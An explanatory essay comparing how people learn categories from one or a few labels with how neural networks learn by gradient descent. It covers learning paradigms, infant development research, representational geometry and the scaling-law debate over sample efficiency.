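# Human learning from few labels compared with the training of neural networks

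## Labels, unlabelled experience and training by gradient descent

People often learn a new word, category or rule from one or two examples. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have usually needed many more. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, until the outputs are right. Psychologists and computer scientists disagree about why people and networks differ so much, partly because they count different things when comparing the two.

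Van der Maas and Stevenson (2022), in *Ask the Expert*, illustrate one-shot learning, or learning from a single example, with a toddler who learns the word "zebra" from one picture in a book. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, cite earlier work in which infants learned a word from one exposure and still knew it a week later.

An image classifier of the 2010s learned the word "zebra" from many labelled photographs. "Zebra" is one of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in object recognition. From 2012 the challenge's training set held 1,281,167 photographs, each with one label, with 732 to 1,300 in each category, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Paid online workers had checked the pictures against a definition of the category, with several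 people voting on the same image. After training on ImageNet, the network Inception-v3 gave "zebra" as its top answer for 92% of a subset of the zebra pictures, according to *Best of both worlds* (2021).

The classifier was trained on roughly a thousand zebra pictures, compared with the toddler's one. But the toddler had spent a year or more looking at things before seeing the book, while a classifier of this kind typically started from random weights.

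### Kinds of learning

A label is a signal from outside the learner that gives the identity of an example or the right answer to a problem. A parent's "zebra" and a teacher's correction of a sum are both labels. Supervised learning is learning from examples that each come with a label. A pupil using flashcards learns this way, as did the ImageNet classifiers. In a 2015 interview, *What can a Deep Learning system do*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of many-layered networks, described the procedure as showing the system a car, telling it "car", letting it adjust its parameters, then moving on to a chair, and continuing for a few million examples. LeCun added that humans and animals do not learn like this, since nobody tells a baby the name of every object it looks at.

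Unsupervised learning means learning the structure of unlabelled data. LeCun gives the human example of a baby who works out that an object hidden behind another is still there. The textbook example in machines is clustering, in which a program groups items by similarity.

In self-supervised learning, the learner predicts one part of the data from the rest. Someone who guesses how a friend's sentence will end, and then hears the ending, gets a correction without anyone acting as a teacher. Language models train on much the same task, using enormous amounts of text. Researchers disagree about how to classify it. Lao (2026), in *Position*, treats it as a branch of unsupervised learning because no person annotates anything. The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, puts it close to supervised learning because the program scores its guess against the missing word and adjusts,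 as it would with a label. For a comparison with children, where the correct answer comes from matters more than how the learner uses it, so self-supervised learning counts as unlabelled.

Rothschild's grouping is still useful. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild agrees about literal labels, but suggests that nature may have ways to turn its own problems into supervised ones. If so, a brain could learn continually from its errors without anyone providing labels.

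Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Zhu and Goldberg (2009), in *Human Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe a child whose father occasionally points at an animal and says "dog!", but who mostly watches animals alone. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes a common machine version called self-training. The program learns from its few labelled examples, guesses labels for the rest, adds its most confident guesses to the labelled set and trains again. Any confident mistakes also enter the training set, which is a weakness of the method. According to *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to AI methods in physics, the labelled examples anchor the task and the unlabelled ones improve the representation, meaning the learner's internal description of what it perceives.

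In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A child learns to ride a bicycle this way by staying up and falling off, and a chess program learns by winning and losing. The reward measures how well an attempt went but does not identify what would have been a better action.

Labels and rewards both carry little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that a label for one of N categories carries on average at most log₂(N) bits. For 1,000 categories that is about 10 bits, so all the labels in the ImageNet training set together carry at most about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. The images contain far more information. This difference is a large part of the appeal of learning from unlabelled data, though a bit of information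 in an image may be less useful to the learner than a bit in a label.

Unlabelled data can also reflect many human choices. Lao notes that photographers centre their subjects and that an image search for "cup" tends to return cups with the handle on the right. In one family of label-free vision networks, accuracy on ImageNet rose with the number of training pictures as long as they showed centred objects, and dropped with more generic pictures. So when a network learns well without labels, the photographers' choices may be part of the reason.

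### What gradient descent does with one example

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. This method measures the network's error, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce it, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction.

One weight is enough to show the consequences. Suppose a unit has to estimate the probability that an animal is a zebra, and its only input, x, is 1 if the animal has stripes and 0 if it has none. For a weight w, the unit's output is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The label y is 1 for "zebra" and 0 for "not a zebra". With the usual measure of error, each example changes the weight by

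step size × (y − p) × x.

If w starts at 0, then p = 0.50 for a striped animal. With a step size of 0.1, one labelled zebra raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p rises to about 0.51. Repeating the same zebra raises p further, but the steps shrink as the error shrinks. It takes about 31 repetitions for p to reach 0.75, about 100 to reach 0.90 and about 1,000 to reach 0.99.

A larger step size lets the unit learn more from each example, but the next example can then undo what it learnt. With a step size of 4.4, one zebra raises p from 0.50 to 0.90. If the next example is a tiger, which is also striped but labelled "not a zebra", the same step size lowers p to about 0.15. With a step size of 0.1, the tiger would have lowered p by only about one percentage point. In a real network each weight contributes to many outputs, so a large correction for zebras also disturbs what the network had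 learnt about horses and pianos. Small steps let the corrections from many examples average out, but they require more repetition.

How much damage a large step does depends on the input. If "has stripes" is replaced with an input that is 1 for zebras and 0 for tigers, then for the tiger x is 0, the change in the weight is 0, and the large step does no damage. A learner whose earlier experience has already produced an input like that can learn "zebra" in one step without this damage, even by gradient descent. Real representations overlap far more than this, so they avoid the damage only partly. Some people also think the brain simply takes the large steps. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern proposes that brains combine very large steps with extremely large networks and small, varied datasets. This is a conjecture about brains and a suggestion for how to train machines.

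### Pre-training and what came after ImageNet

Engineers commonly use pre-training, a long first stage of training on broad data, to produce useful inputs before they introduce labels. Fine-tuning then changes the pre-trained network's weights by training it further on new examples. In the early version that Bengio and his co-authors describe, the first layer learnt features from which it could reconstruct the input, the second learnt to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on upwards. Labels were then used to adjust these features. Much of what pre-training extracts may be irrelevant to the final task, but this waste matters little when labels cost much more than computation.

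Today's large models get most of their training from self-supervised prediction. According to the 2026 essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, nearly all the computing for current language models goes to pre-training and to reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. In computer vision, Lao describes pre-trained networks as the default starting point. The contrast between a child with one label and a network with a million is therefore partly historical, because it fits ImageNet classifiers well but modern language models badly. Pre-training still proceeds in small steps, however, since it is itself gradient descent, over far more data than ImageNet held.

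Pre-trained language models can also learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Given a single example of an unfamiliar notation, a leading model will often use it correctly. Because the weights stay the same, this doesn't damage what the model has already learnt, but the model can't use the new notation once the example is no longer in its input, unless someone trains the model on it.

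### Three quantities that people confuse

Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given number of examples or amount of experience. The term can refer to at least three counts: the number of labels, the total amount of data, and the number of examples needed to learn one more skill.

Qiu and Leong varied the number of labels and held the rest constant. They showed six pairs of novel objects per category to 24 children aged five to seven and to a network, and gave names for one, three or all six of the pairs. Going from one named pair to six raised the children's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a group that size. The network improved reliably with more labels; on categories defined by shape, with pairs that were easy to compare, its accuracy rose from 53% to 80%. But on categories defined by size, again with easily compared pairs,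 the network outscored the children with one label, 91% to 69%. The two tasks did not match exactly, because the network received a same-or-different signal with the unnamed pairs while the children heard only "Look at these!"

People who compare the words a child hears with the text in a language model's training set are comparing total data, which differs by several orders of magnitude. Almost none of that text has labels like those in the zebra example, so we can learn little from the gap about how many labels a network needs.

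Learning one more skill can take little data even when the learner's total experience is huge. MIT Technology Review's *machines can now recognize something after seeing it once* describes a Google DeepMind network from the mid-2010s that had to train on several hundred categories of ImageNet pictures, but could then learn a new one, such as dogs, from one picture. Similarly, Russakovsky and colleagues had a trained annotator take the ImageNet test with 13 sample pictures per category to consult, in addition to a lifetime of looking at things. On 1,500 images, the annotator beat the best network of 2014 by about 1.7 percentage points, though networks have since pulled ahead.

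In the 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he thinks today's models do worst at learning additional skills. He argues that the trillions of words used in pre-training may be excusable, but companies still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each additional office task, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

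### The claim and its rivals

The idea that unlabelled experience explains fast human learning contains three separate claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

- **Most human learning is unlabelled.** This is a matter of counting how often names, corrections and answers actually reach a learner. It would fail if parents, playmates and the physical world turned out to correct children far more than casual observation suggests.
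- **Unlabelled experience builds context that makes labels go far.** Context-building means forming, without labels or reward, the knowledge into which later examples fit. The test is to give two groups the same labels after different unlabelled experience. People might watch the world for years and gain little from it that helps with the next label.
- **Learning then comes suddenly.** This concerns the shape of the learning curve. Someone might need only five labels and still improve bit by bit over the five.

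Three competing views try to explain the difference between people and networks. The first is that children form categories mostly from unlabelled experience, so the word "zebra" only has to attach to a category the child already has. The second, which Patel defends, is that people have a more efficient way of learning and would learn more than a network from the same data. The third is that people receive more data and feedback than is usually counted, including input from all their senses and help from their parents. The psychologist Linda Smith observes in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don’t?* that parents teach a name best when they say it while the child has a clean view of the object.

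## The view that unlabelled experience does most of the work

On this view, a toddler who sees the zebra picture can already tell animals from furniture and one animal from another, mostly without having heard their names.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, popularized the idea among computer scientists that people learn mostly from unlabelled experience. In a 2014 Reddit Q&A, Hinton argued that because the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, experience would have to determine about 100,000 connections per second, and only the senses deliver that much information. His argument holds only if data must determine every connection, which may not be true. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25 million weights and learns well from 1.28 million photographs. In a 2016 lecture, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which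 unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry.

### What infants learn before they can use labels

In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) base a theory of infancy on this idea. They propose that babies spend their helpless first year building something similar to a foundation model, a large pre-trained network that engineers can adapt to many tasks.

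The argument starts from the question of why human babies develop so slowly. A foal walks on the day it is born, while a baby typically takes seven months to roll over and a year to walk. The traditional explanation is that the mother's body forces an early birth, either because upright walking narrowed the pelvis or because she cannot supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy. The baby is then born with an unfinished brain and has to wait for it to mature. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) still gives both limits as reasons why humans cannot be born later.

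Cusack and colleagues dispute that the newborn brain is especially unfinished. They use a model that lines up 271 events in brain development across 18 species of mammal. The events follow much the same order and relative timing in each species, so biologists can compare where birth falls in the sequence. It comes early in mice and fairly late in humans. By birth, most human brain structures have produced their neurons and grown the long fibres that connect them. The brain still has to form many connections between cells and coat its fibres in myelin, which speeds up signals, and much of this happens in the first year. Brain scans also show that newborns have wiring close to an adult's and coordinated networks for hearing, sight and movement.

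Brain size alone can't settle whether the older explanation is right, though it seems at first to favour it. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 placental mammals and found that humans are born with slightly less than 25% of their adult brain size, the lowest share of any primate in the sample. It attributed this to an adult brain that is larger than expected for a primate, not to a newborn brain that is smaller than expected. The human brain grows unusually much after birth, but that growth could follow a genetic plan, store what the baby learns, or both.

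Cusack and colleagues argue by elimination that self-supervised learning is the main candidate for how infants learn. Infants know very few words before about eight months, so names can teach them little, and they can do so little that rewards have few actions to strengthen. Their senses, though, already supply a great deal of data. The researchers estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, which makes about 1.3 million objects in a year, roughly the number of photographs in the ImageNet training set. The elimination isn't complete, because a parent's smile or attention can also act as a reward, and Cusack and colleagues accept that such rewards probably contribute.

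Engineers often divide a neural network into an encoder, which turns the input into a compact description, and an output part, which uses the description to name something or choose an action. Cusack and colleagues propose that a baby first trains only the encoder. Because the encoder is not yet connected to any outputs, the baby can't act on what it has learnt and appears helpless. Labels and rewards then train the outputs, which happens quickly because the encoder is already trained. They cite simulated robots as a precedent. A robot that learns to walk purely from rewards needs complete retraining before it can do another task, while one that first watches without acting can adapt to many.

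The theory makes predictions that brain scans can test. Areas in parts of the temporal and frontal lobes that classify things or select actions should become involved only after the helpless period. Infants' brain activity should at first resemble that of networks trained without labels, and only later that of networks trained with them. Babies should also learn about the non-social world at least as quickly as about people. This last prediction distinguishes the theory from the view in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) that long dependency serves social learning. Cusack and colleagues' own review includes the finding that paying attention to something visible already engages the frontal lobes early in the first year, which fits the predicted timing poorly. They could reply that attending is different from selecting an action.

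Cusack's laboratory has since shown pictures from 12 categories to awake two-month-olds and obtained usable brain scans from 101 of them (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*). In the part of the brain that adults use to recognise objects, two pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than two from different categories. This held after the researchers controlled for size, colour, elongation and compactness. A network trained on pictures, with or without labels, matched the infants' activity better than an untrained one did.

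So the brain has something like visual categories months before a child has words to attach to them. It is less clear that these categories come from experience. Two months of blurred vision gives a baby little to learn from, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether babies learn the categories or are born with them. If they are inborn, children still need few labels, but because of evolution rather than unlabelled experience.

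Cusack and colleagues raise a related objection themselves. Macaques have a shorter helpless period than humans, yet their visual representations appear quite similar to ours, so good vision does not seem to require a long helpless infancy. The researchers suggest that the human version contains extra features for visual skills that only humans have, but they leave the search for those features to future work. They also concede that walking upright, or how much the brain grows, might explain part of the delay in movement.

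These objections weaken the account of why babies are helpless more than the account of how they learn. A baby might be helpless because its mother's pelvis limits its size at birth, or because its legs are undeveloped, and still spend its first year learning to see.

### What an older learner brings to a task

Samuel Knoche extends the argument to learners of any age in the June 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Its central claim is that fast learning depends largely on the representations a learner already has. These act as a prior, a set of expectations about the task that the learner holds before seeing any examples. A learner with a strong prior can rule out nearly all the remaining possibilities from a few examples, but would otherwise need a lot of data for even a simple task.

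On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already had nearly two decades of pre-training. Likewise, a toddler can learn a label such as "zebra" from a few examples because she already divides the world into objects, agents, actions and substances.

Knoche's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game to make people's ordinary knowledge useless. They replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different and turned the game on its side. Each change slowed people down. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, players explored almost at random and took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. A program that learned through curiosity, tested on a smaller version, was largely unaffected by the loss of meaningful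 objects and visible footholds, because it had never relied on them.

The experiment shows that people's speed in a new game comes largely from what they already know, which supports the claim that prior knowledge reduces the number of examples people need. But it provides little evidence about whether that knowledge came without labels. Someone may have told the players that keys open doors, and their expectation that things fall may be partly inborn.

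Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher interested in neuroscience, agrees in the comments that it is unfair to compare thirty hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's entire training data. But he points out that nobody has a general learning program that could spend 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If he is right, childhood provides more than a large amount of the kinds of pre-training that engineers now know how to do.

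### How one label can be enough

A small example shows exactly how much unlabelled data can help. Suppose two kinds of animal, A and B, are equally common and differ in one measurement, x. The values of x form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind, centred on −2 for one and +2 for the other. The best boundary is at 0, two units from each centre. An animal falls on the wrong side if its value of x is more than two standard deviations from its own kind's centre, towards the other centre, which happens with probability e = 0.02275. Because the curves overlap, the lowest possible error rate is about 2.3%.

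A learner who has measured a huge number of these animals without hearing a single name can still work out both curves and the boundary, because the measurements form two humps. The only thing the learner doesn't know is which hump is A, and without labels it has to guess. Half the time the guess is right and the error is 2.3%. The other half, the names are swapped and the error is 97.7%, so the average error is 50%.

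Then someone points to one animal and says "A". The learner gives that name to the hump on the animal's side of the boundary. This is a mistake only if the animal is itself on the wrong side, which has probability e. The expected error is

(1 − e) × e + e × (1 − e) = 2e(1 − e) ≈ 0.0445,

or just under 4.5%. One label has removed nearly all the avoidable error.

With three labelled animals, the learner can decide which hump is A by majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three animals are on the wrong side of the boundary, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.0015. The expected error is then 0.9985 × e + 0.0015 × (1 − e) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%, compared with the floor of 2.3%. Giving more weight to animals far from the boundary, whose labels are more reliable, brings the error even closer to the floor.

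Castelli and Cover (1995), in *On the exponential value of labeled samples*, proved more generally that, with unlimited unlabelled data, the gap between the learner's error and the lowest possible error shrinks exponentially as labels are added. For the two curves above, each additional label divides this gap by at least seven if the learner makes the best use of the labels.

The theorem requires that the learner know what family of shapes the curves come from, here bell curves, and that only one pair of curves could have produced the mixture. A flat spread of values from 0 to 10 fails the second condition because it could come from two flat groups that meet at 3 or from two that meet at 7, and no amount of unlabelled data would show which.

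The example also shows how little unlabelled data may add when a problem is easy. A learner with no unlabelled experience, given one A and one B, could place the boundary halfway between them, and its error would average about 5.3%. The experienced learner would reach 2.5% with the same two labels. Earlier experience halves the error, but the inexperienced learner was already doing well, because only one measurement mattered and someone had already chosen it. A photograph consists of many thousands of measurements, and hardly any of them is much use by itself for recognising a zebra.

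### Learning a kind never seen before

The two-curve learner had seen many As and Bs before hearing their names. But a toddler with a picture book has probably never seen a zebra, and so has no past examples to attach the word to. Earlier experience has to help in a different way, by producing a representation in which even new kinds of thing are easy to separate.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied what makes a representation good for learning from few examples. They took a ResNet-50 network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, froze its weights and tested it on 1,000 new categories, including animals such as the coati and the numbat. For each pair of categories, they averaged the network's internal responses to the example pictures in each category, then assigned each test picture to the category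 whose average was closer to the network's response to that picture. This was correct 92.0% of the time with one example per category and 98.6% with five, compared with 50% for guessing. The same rule scored only about 50 to 65% on raw pixels or the responses of an untrained network. Since the rule was the same in every case, the improvement came from the representation.

The authors then explained the accuracy geometrically. A network's response to a picture is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and all the pictures of coatis form a cloud of points. For test pictures from cloud a, compared with cloud b, the main terms of their formula are

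S = ½ × (d² + r/m) ÷ √(1/(Dm) + v_b/m + v_a).

The error is the share of a bell curve that lies more than S standard deviations above its mean, so a larger S means fewer mistakes. The number of examples per category is m. The other quantities describe the clouds:

- d² is the squared distance between the two centres, relative to the squared radius of cloud a. Clouds that are far apart and compact are easier to separate.
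- r is the squared radius of b divided by that of a, minus 1. It is zero when the clouds are the same size. When a is the larger cloud, r is negative and more of a's pictures end up on the wrong side.
- D is roughly the number of directions in which cloud a varies.
- v_a and v_b measure how far each cloud spreads along the line between the centres, where variation does most harm.

Surprisingly, the learner makes fewer errors when D is larger. Suppose two clouds of equal size have d² = 0.5 and no spread along the line between them, and the learner sees one example of each. If the clouds vary in 5 directions, S is 0.56 and the error is 29%. If they vary in 50, S is 1.77 and the error is about 4%. The learner classifies a new picture by comparing its distances to the examples. These distances are more reliable when variation is spread over many directions, because chance differences in each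 direction tend to cancel out. However, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) note in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that clouds with fewer dimensions are better for storing many familiar categories.

Differences in size can lead to more errors in one category than the other. After one example of each flower, the rule correctly classified 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

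Sorscher and colleagues also applied the averaging rule to recordings from neurons in macaques that were looking at 64 computer-generated objects. With five examples, the rule was 84% accurate on responses from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and 69% accurate on responses from an earlier stage. So a very simple rule can also learn from few examples when it uses the representation in a monkey's visual system, though the researchers ran the rule on a computer and did not test whether the monkeys learned that way. Human brains may achieve a similar result in a different way from networks. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that the distance between centres accounts for which human visual areas separate categories well, whereas in most network layers the number of dimensions matters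 more.

Sorscher and colleagues' main network is weak evidence for unlabelled learning, because its pre-training used more than a million labels. They also tested SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. It performed well too, and its representations had similar geometry. Another of their examples, CLIP, learns from pictures paired with captions, so it relied on people's descriptions of the pictures.

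### When labels do not follow the clusters

This view depends on things that lie close together in the learner's representation usually having the same name, and on the boundaries between names falling in the gaps between clusters. Unlabelled data can show where those gaps are, but not whether people's categories are divided there.

The two curves also show what happens when the clusters don't match the labels. Suppose the animals and humps are the same, but the label is now "dangerous", and an animal is dangerous only if x is above 2, the middle of the right-hand hump. A learner that trusts the clusters will still place the boundary at 0 and call one hump dangerous and the other safe. After one label, its expected error is 37.5%, compared with 4.5% in the earlier example. A quarter of the time, the labelled animal is a safe one from the right-hand hump, so the learner concludes that the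 left-hand hump is the dangerous one. More labels correct that mistake, but the error then stays at 25%, because half of the right-hand hump is always misclassified. Calling every animal safe would give the same error.

A learner that had never seen the unlabelled animals would eventually do better. Suppose it knows only that danger increases with x, and sets the boundary at the lowest x labelled "dangerous" so far. It makes a mistake only when a new animal is dangerous and has a lower x than every animal already labelled dangerous, so its average error after n labels is at most 1/(n + 1). Twenty labels bring that error below 5%. The first learner does worse because of its experience with the unlabelled animals, unless it notices that the labels contradict the clusters and abandons the clusters.

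Unlabelled examples may be worth very little without some assumption that connects labels to the data. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) compares learners who know the distribution of unlabelled examples perfectly with learners who know nothing about it. When the label copies one of n yes-or-no features and the learner has to find out which, knowing the distribution can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. It does not reduce the number of labels needed when any rule could be the right one.

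Unlabelled data is also less useful when the learner assumes the wrong shape for the clusters. According to *Comparing the value of labeled and unlabeled data*, which analyses one family of statistical methods, a labelled example is worth a fixed multiple of an unlabelled one if the assumed model is correct. If the model is wrong, learning from unlabelled data alone adds a systematic error, and labels become relatively more valuable.

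For people, whether clusters match names depends on the word. Names for animals and household objects often mark groups that look different from one another, so a child who has learnt to see those groups needs few labelled examples. But an uncle can look like any other man, and a poisonous berry can look like an edible one, so years of watching people or looking at berries may not reveal the boundary. Even where clusters and names match, experiments are needed to find out whether people use unlabelled examples to place their category boundaries, as the two-curve learner does.

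## The view that people have a more efficient way of learning

Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that today's language models, like people, bring a great deal of knowledge to a new task, but still need far more examples than people to learn each new skill. If he is right, people's advantage must come at least partly from a better way of learning.

### The next skill

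In his best argument, Patel counts only the training that follows pre-training. By then, a model has already read far more about law or office software than any lawyer or secretary. Yet to produce training material, companies such as Mercor and Surge still recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. These experts write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The models also practise far more than people do. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while in a common method of reinforcement learning the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

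He gives a similar example from robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Programs trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't use robots for complex, open-ended work. The robot itself is evidently capable of the work, because a person can do it by controlling the same machine.

The office examples show how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company with millions of customers has good reason to keep buying examples until the model rarely fails. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which much less data than usual was enough. The researchers gave pre-trained language models further training on mathematical text. When they trained several models repeatedly on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged the models' predictions, the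 results were better than those of the standard method on all 73 billion. But 4 billion tokens is still about as much text as 30,000 novels, which is far more mathematics than any student reads.

Steven Byrnes also takes earlier experience into account when he argues that no known program could have the equivalent of an 18-year childhood and then learn to drive in 30 hours. His evidence is that nobody has done this, even though it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

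Samuel Knoche, who thinks the gap mostly disappears on closer inspection, doubts that it would be easier. A network with that much general knowledge might not fit in a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes thinks neither size nor cost explains why nobody has built such a system.

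Knoche concedes much of the point, since his estimate of two years of driving is far more than 30 hours and he accepts that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. But Byrnes relies on an experiment that nobody has reported running at full scale. The lack of such a report is evidence against current methods only if someone with enough computing power had a good reason to try the experiment.

### Would a bigger network need less data?

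The brain may simply be larger than current networks. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters (weights). Knoche uses 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest models. Both treat one synapse as equivalent to one parameter, which is little more than a guess.

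Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. Knoche argues that this favored the evolution of larger brains, because animals are more strictly limited in experience, by their lifespan, than in brain size. AI companies have had plenty of text but limited computing power, so they have trained relatively small networks on huge amounts of data.

Patel's reply uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

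L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict every next word.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data.
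- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink.

Adding parameters shrinks only the size term, A/N^a. The saving in data therefore depends on how large that term was at the start.

Patel starts with a compute-optimal model, one with the best balance of size and data for its computing budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so increasing N by 1% means reducing D by about 1%. This lowers the size term by about a% of its value and raises the data term by about b% of its value. At the best balance the two changes cancel out:

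a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes, and reduce the data to an amount D′ that leaves the loss unchanged:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The factor doesn't depend on A, B or the size of the original model. With the exponents published in 2022, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it is about 8.5, close to the "factor of ~10" in Patel's essay. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than current models, so even an infinitely large network would still be far less efficient than people.

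Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the exponents were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, then fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the DeepMind researchers had rounded b down from 0.2849. The corrected exponents, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, help Patel's argument by reducing the factor to 7.1. A more recent fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) has exponents of about 0.35 and 0.46, which reduce the factor further, to 6.2.

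DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the same loss. That is still nearly a thousand times the roughly 200 million that Patel estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood.

### How far the formula can be trusted

Patel's factor applies only to compute-optimal models, which many of today's models are not. Companies train them on extra data so that a smaller network, which is cheaper to run, can perform well enough. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount. Most of the avoidable loss in such a model comes from its small size, so extra parameters help more than they would in a compute-optimal model. With the corrected exponents,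 an infinitely large network could match such a model using about 180 times less data. That is much better than a factor of 10, though still short of Patel's thousands. The same reasoning suggests that size explains more of the gap in driving, where the network has to fit in a car.

The exponents are also uncertain. If a and b were equal, both would have to be about 0.10 for unlimited parameters to cut the data needed a thousandfold. The corrected values are more than three times that, with standard errors of only 0.02, but standard errors can understate the uncertainty when researchers extrapolate. For each of four sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for versions of the formula that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. At much larger scales, these versions' predictions of the computing needed to reach the same loss differed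 by a factor of 14 to 146. An infinitely large network is even further from anything researchers have trained, so 7.1 is a rough guide at best.

A more basic limitation is that the formula describes one kind of network, trained in one standard way, mostly without repeating text. Kim and colleagues studied training with a fixed 200 million tokens, about Patel's figure for a person, and unlimited computing. Under standard training, even with repeated passes over the text, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it memorised too much of the training text. Performance kept improving with network size only when the researchers greatly strengthened weight decay, a technique that discourages memorisation by pulling every weight towards zero. Their largest networks did best with weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual. The exponent for network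 size was then 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the 2022 fit.

Combining stronger weight decay with averaging over many networks improved the results further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss this combination could reach. All of these networks learned by gradient descent, so gradient descent alone doesn't determine how much data a network needs. But the improvement is small compared with the gap between networks and people. Nobody has tested whether it multiplies with the factor of 7.1, and even if it did so fully, the total saving would be about 37-fold.

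Another problem with Patel's calculation is that it estimates how much data a network needs to reach the same loss, but people don't reach that loss. Knoche points out that language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022. A person learns to reason and do a job from relatively little text while remaining a mediocre predictor of text. A network might need less data to reason as well as a person if it didn't also have to predict text better than a person does, but the formula can't be used to work out how much less.

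Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". This seems likely, but part of the difference could come from the data people learn from, as well as from a better way of learning. His work with Han shows how much data matters. They trained small language models with every combination of the public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, while better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This supports Patel's suspicion in June that learning methods had improved less than data. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models.

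### Replay and planning

People can also learn from an experience more than once. They remember it, imagine how it could have gone differently and plan what to do next time. Knoche thinks this accounts for part of the gap. Programs that practise inside a learned model of a game can learn some games from a few hours of play, but language models make little use of this technique. He thinks companies have had little reason to get more out of each example because they have had so much text.

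Byrnes objects that practice in the head should be counted too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trained on 40 million games against itself. If a later program needed only 100 real games and played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still count all 40 million when comparing it with a person. He thinks mental practice replaces new experience rather than adding to it, because a person playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else.

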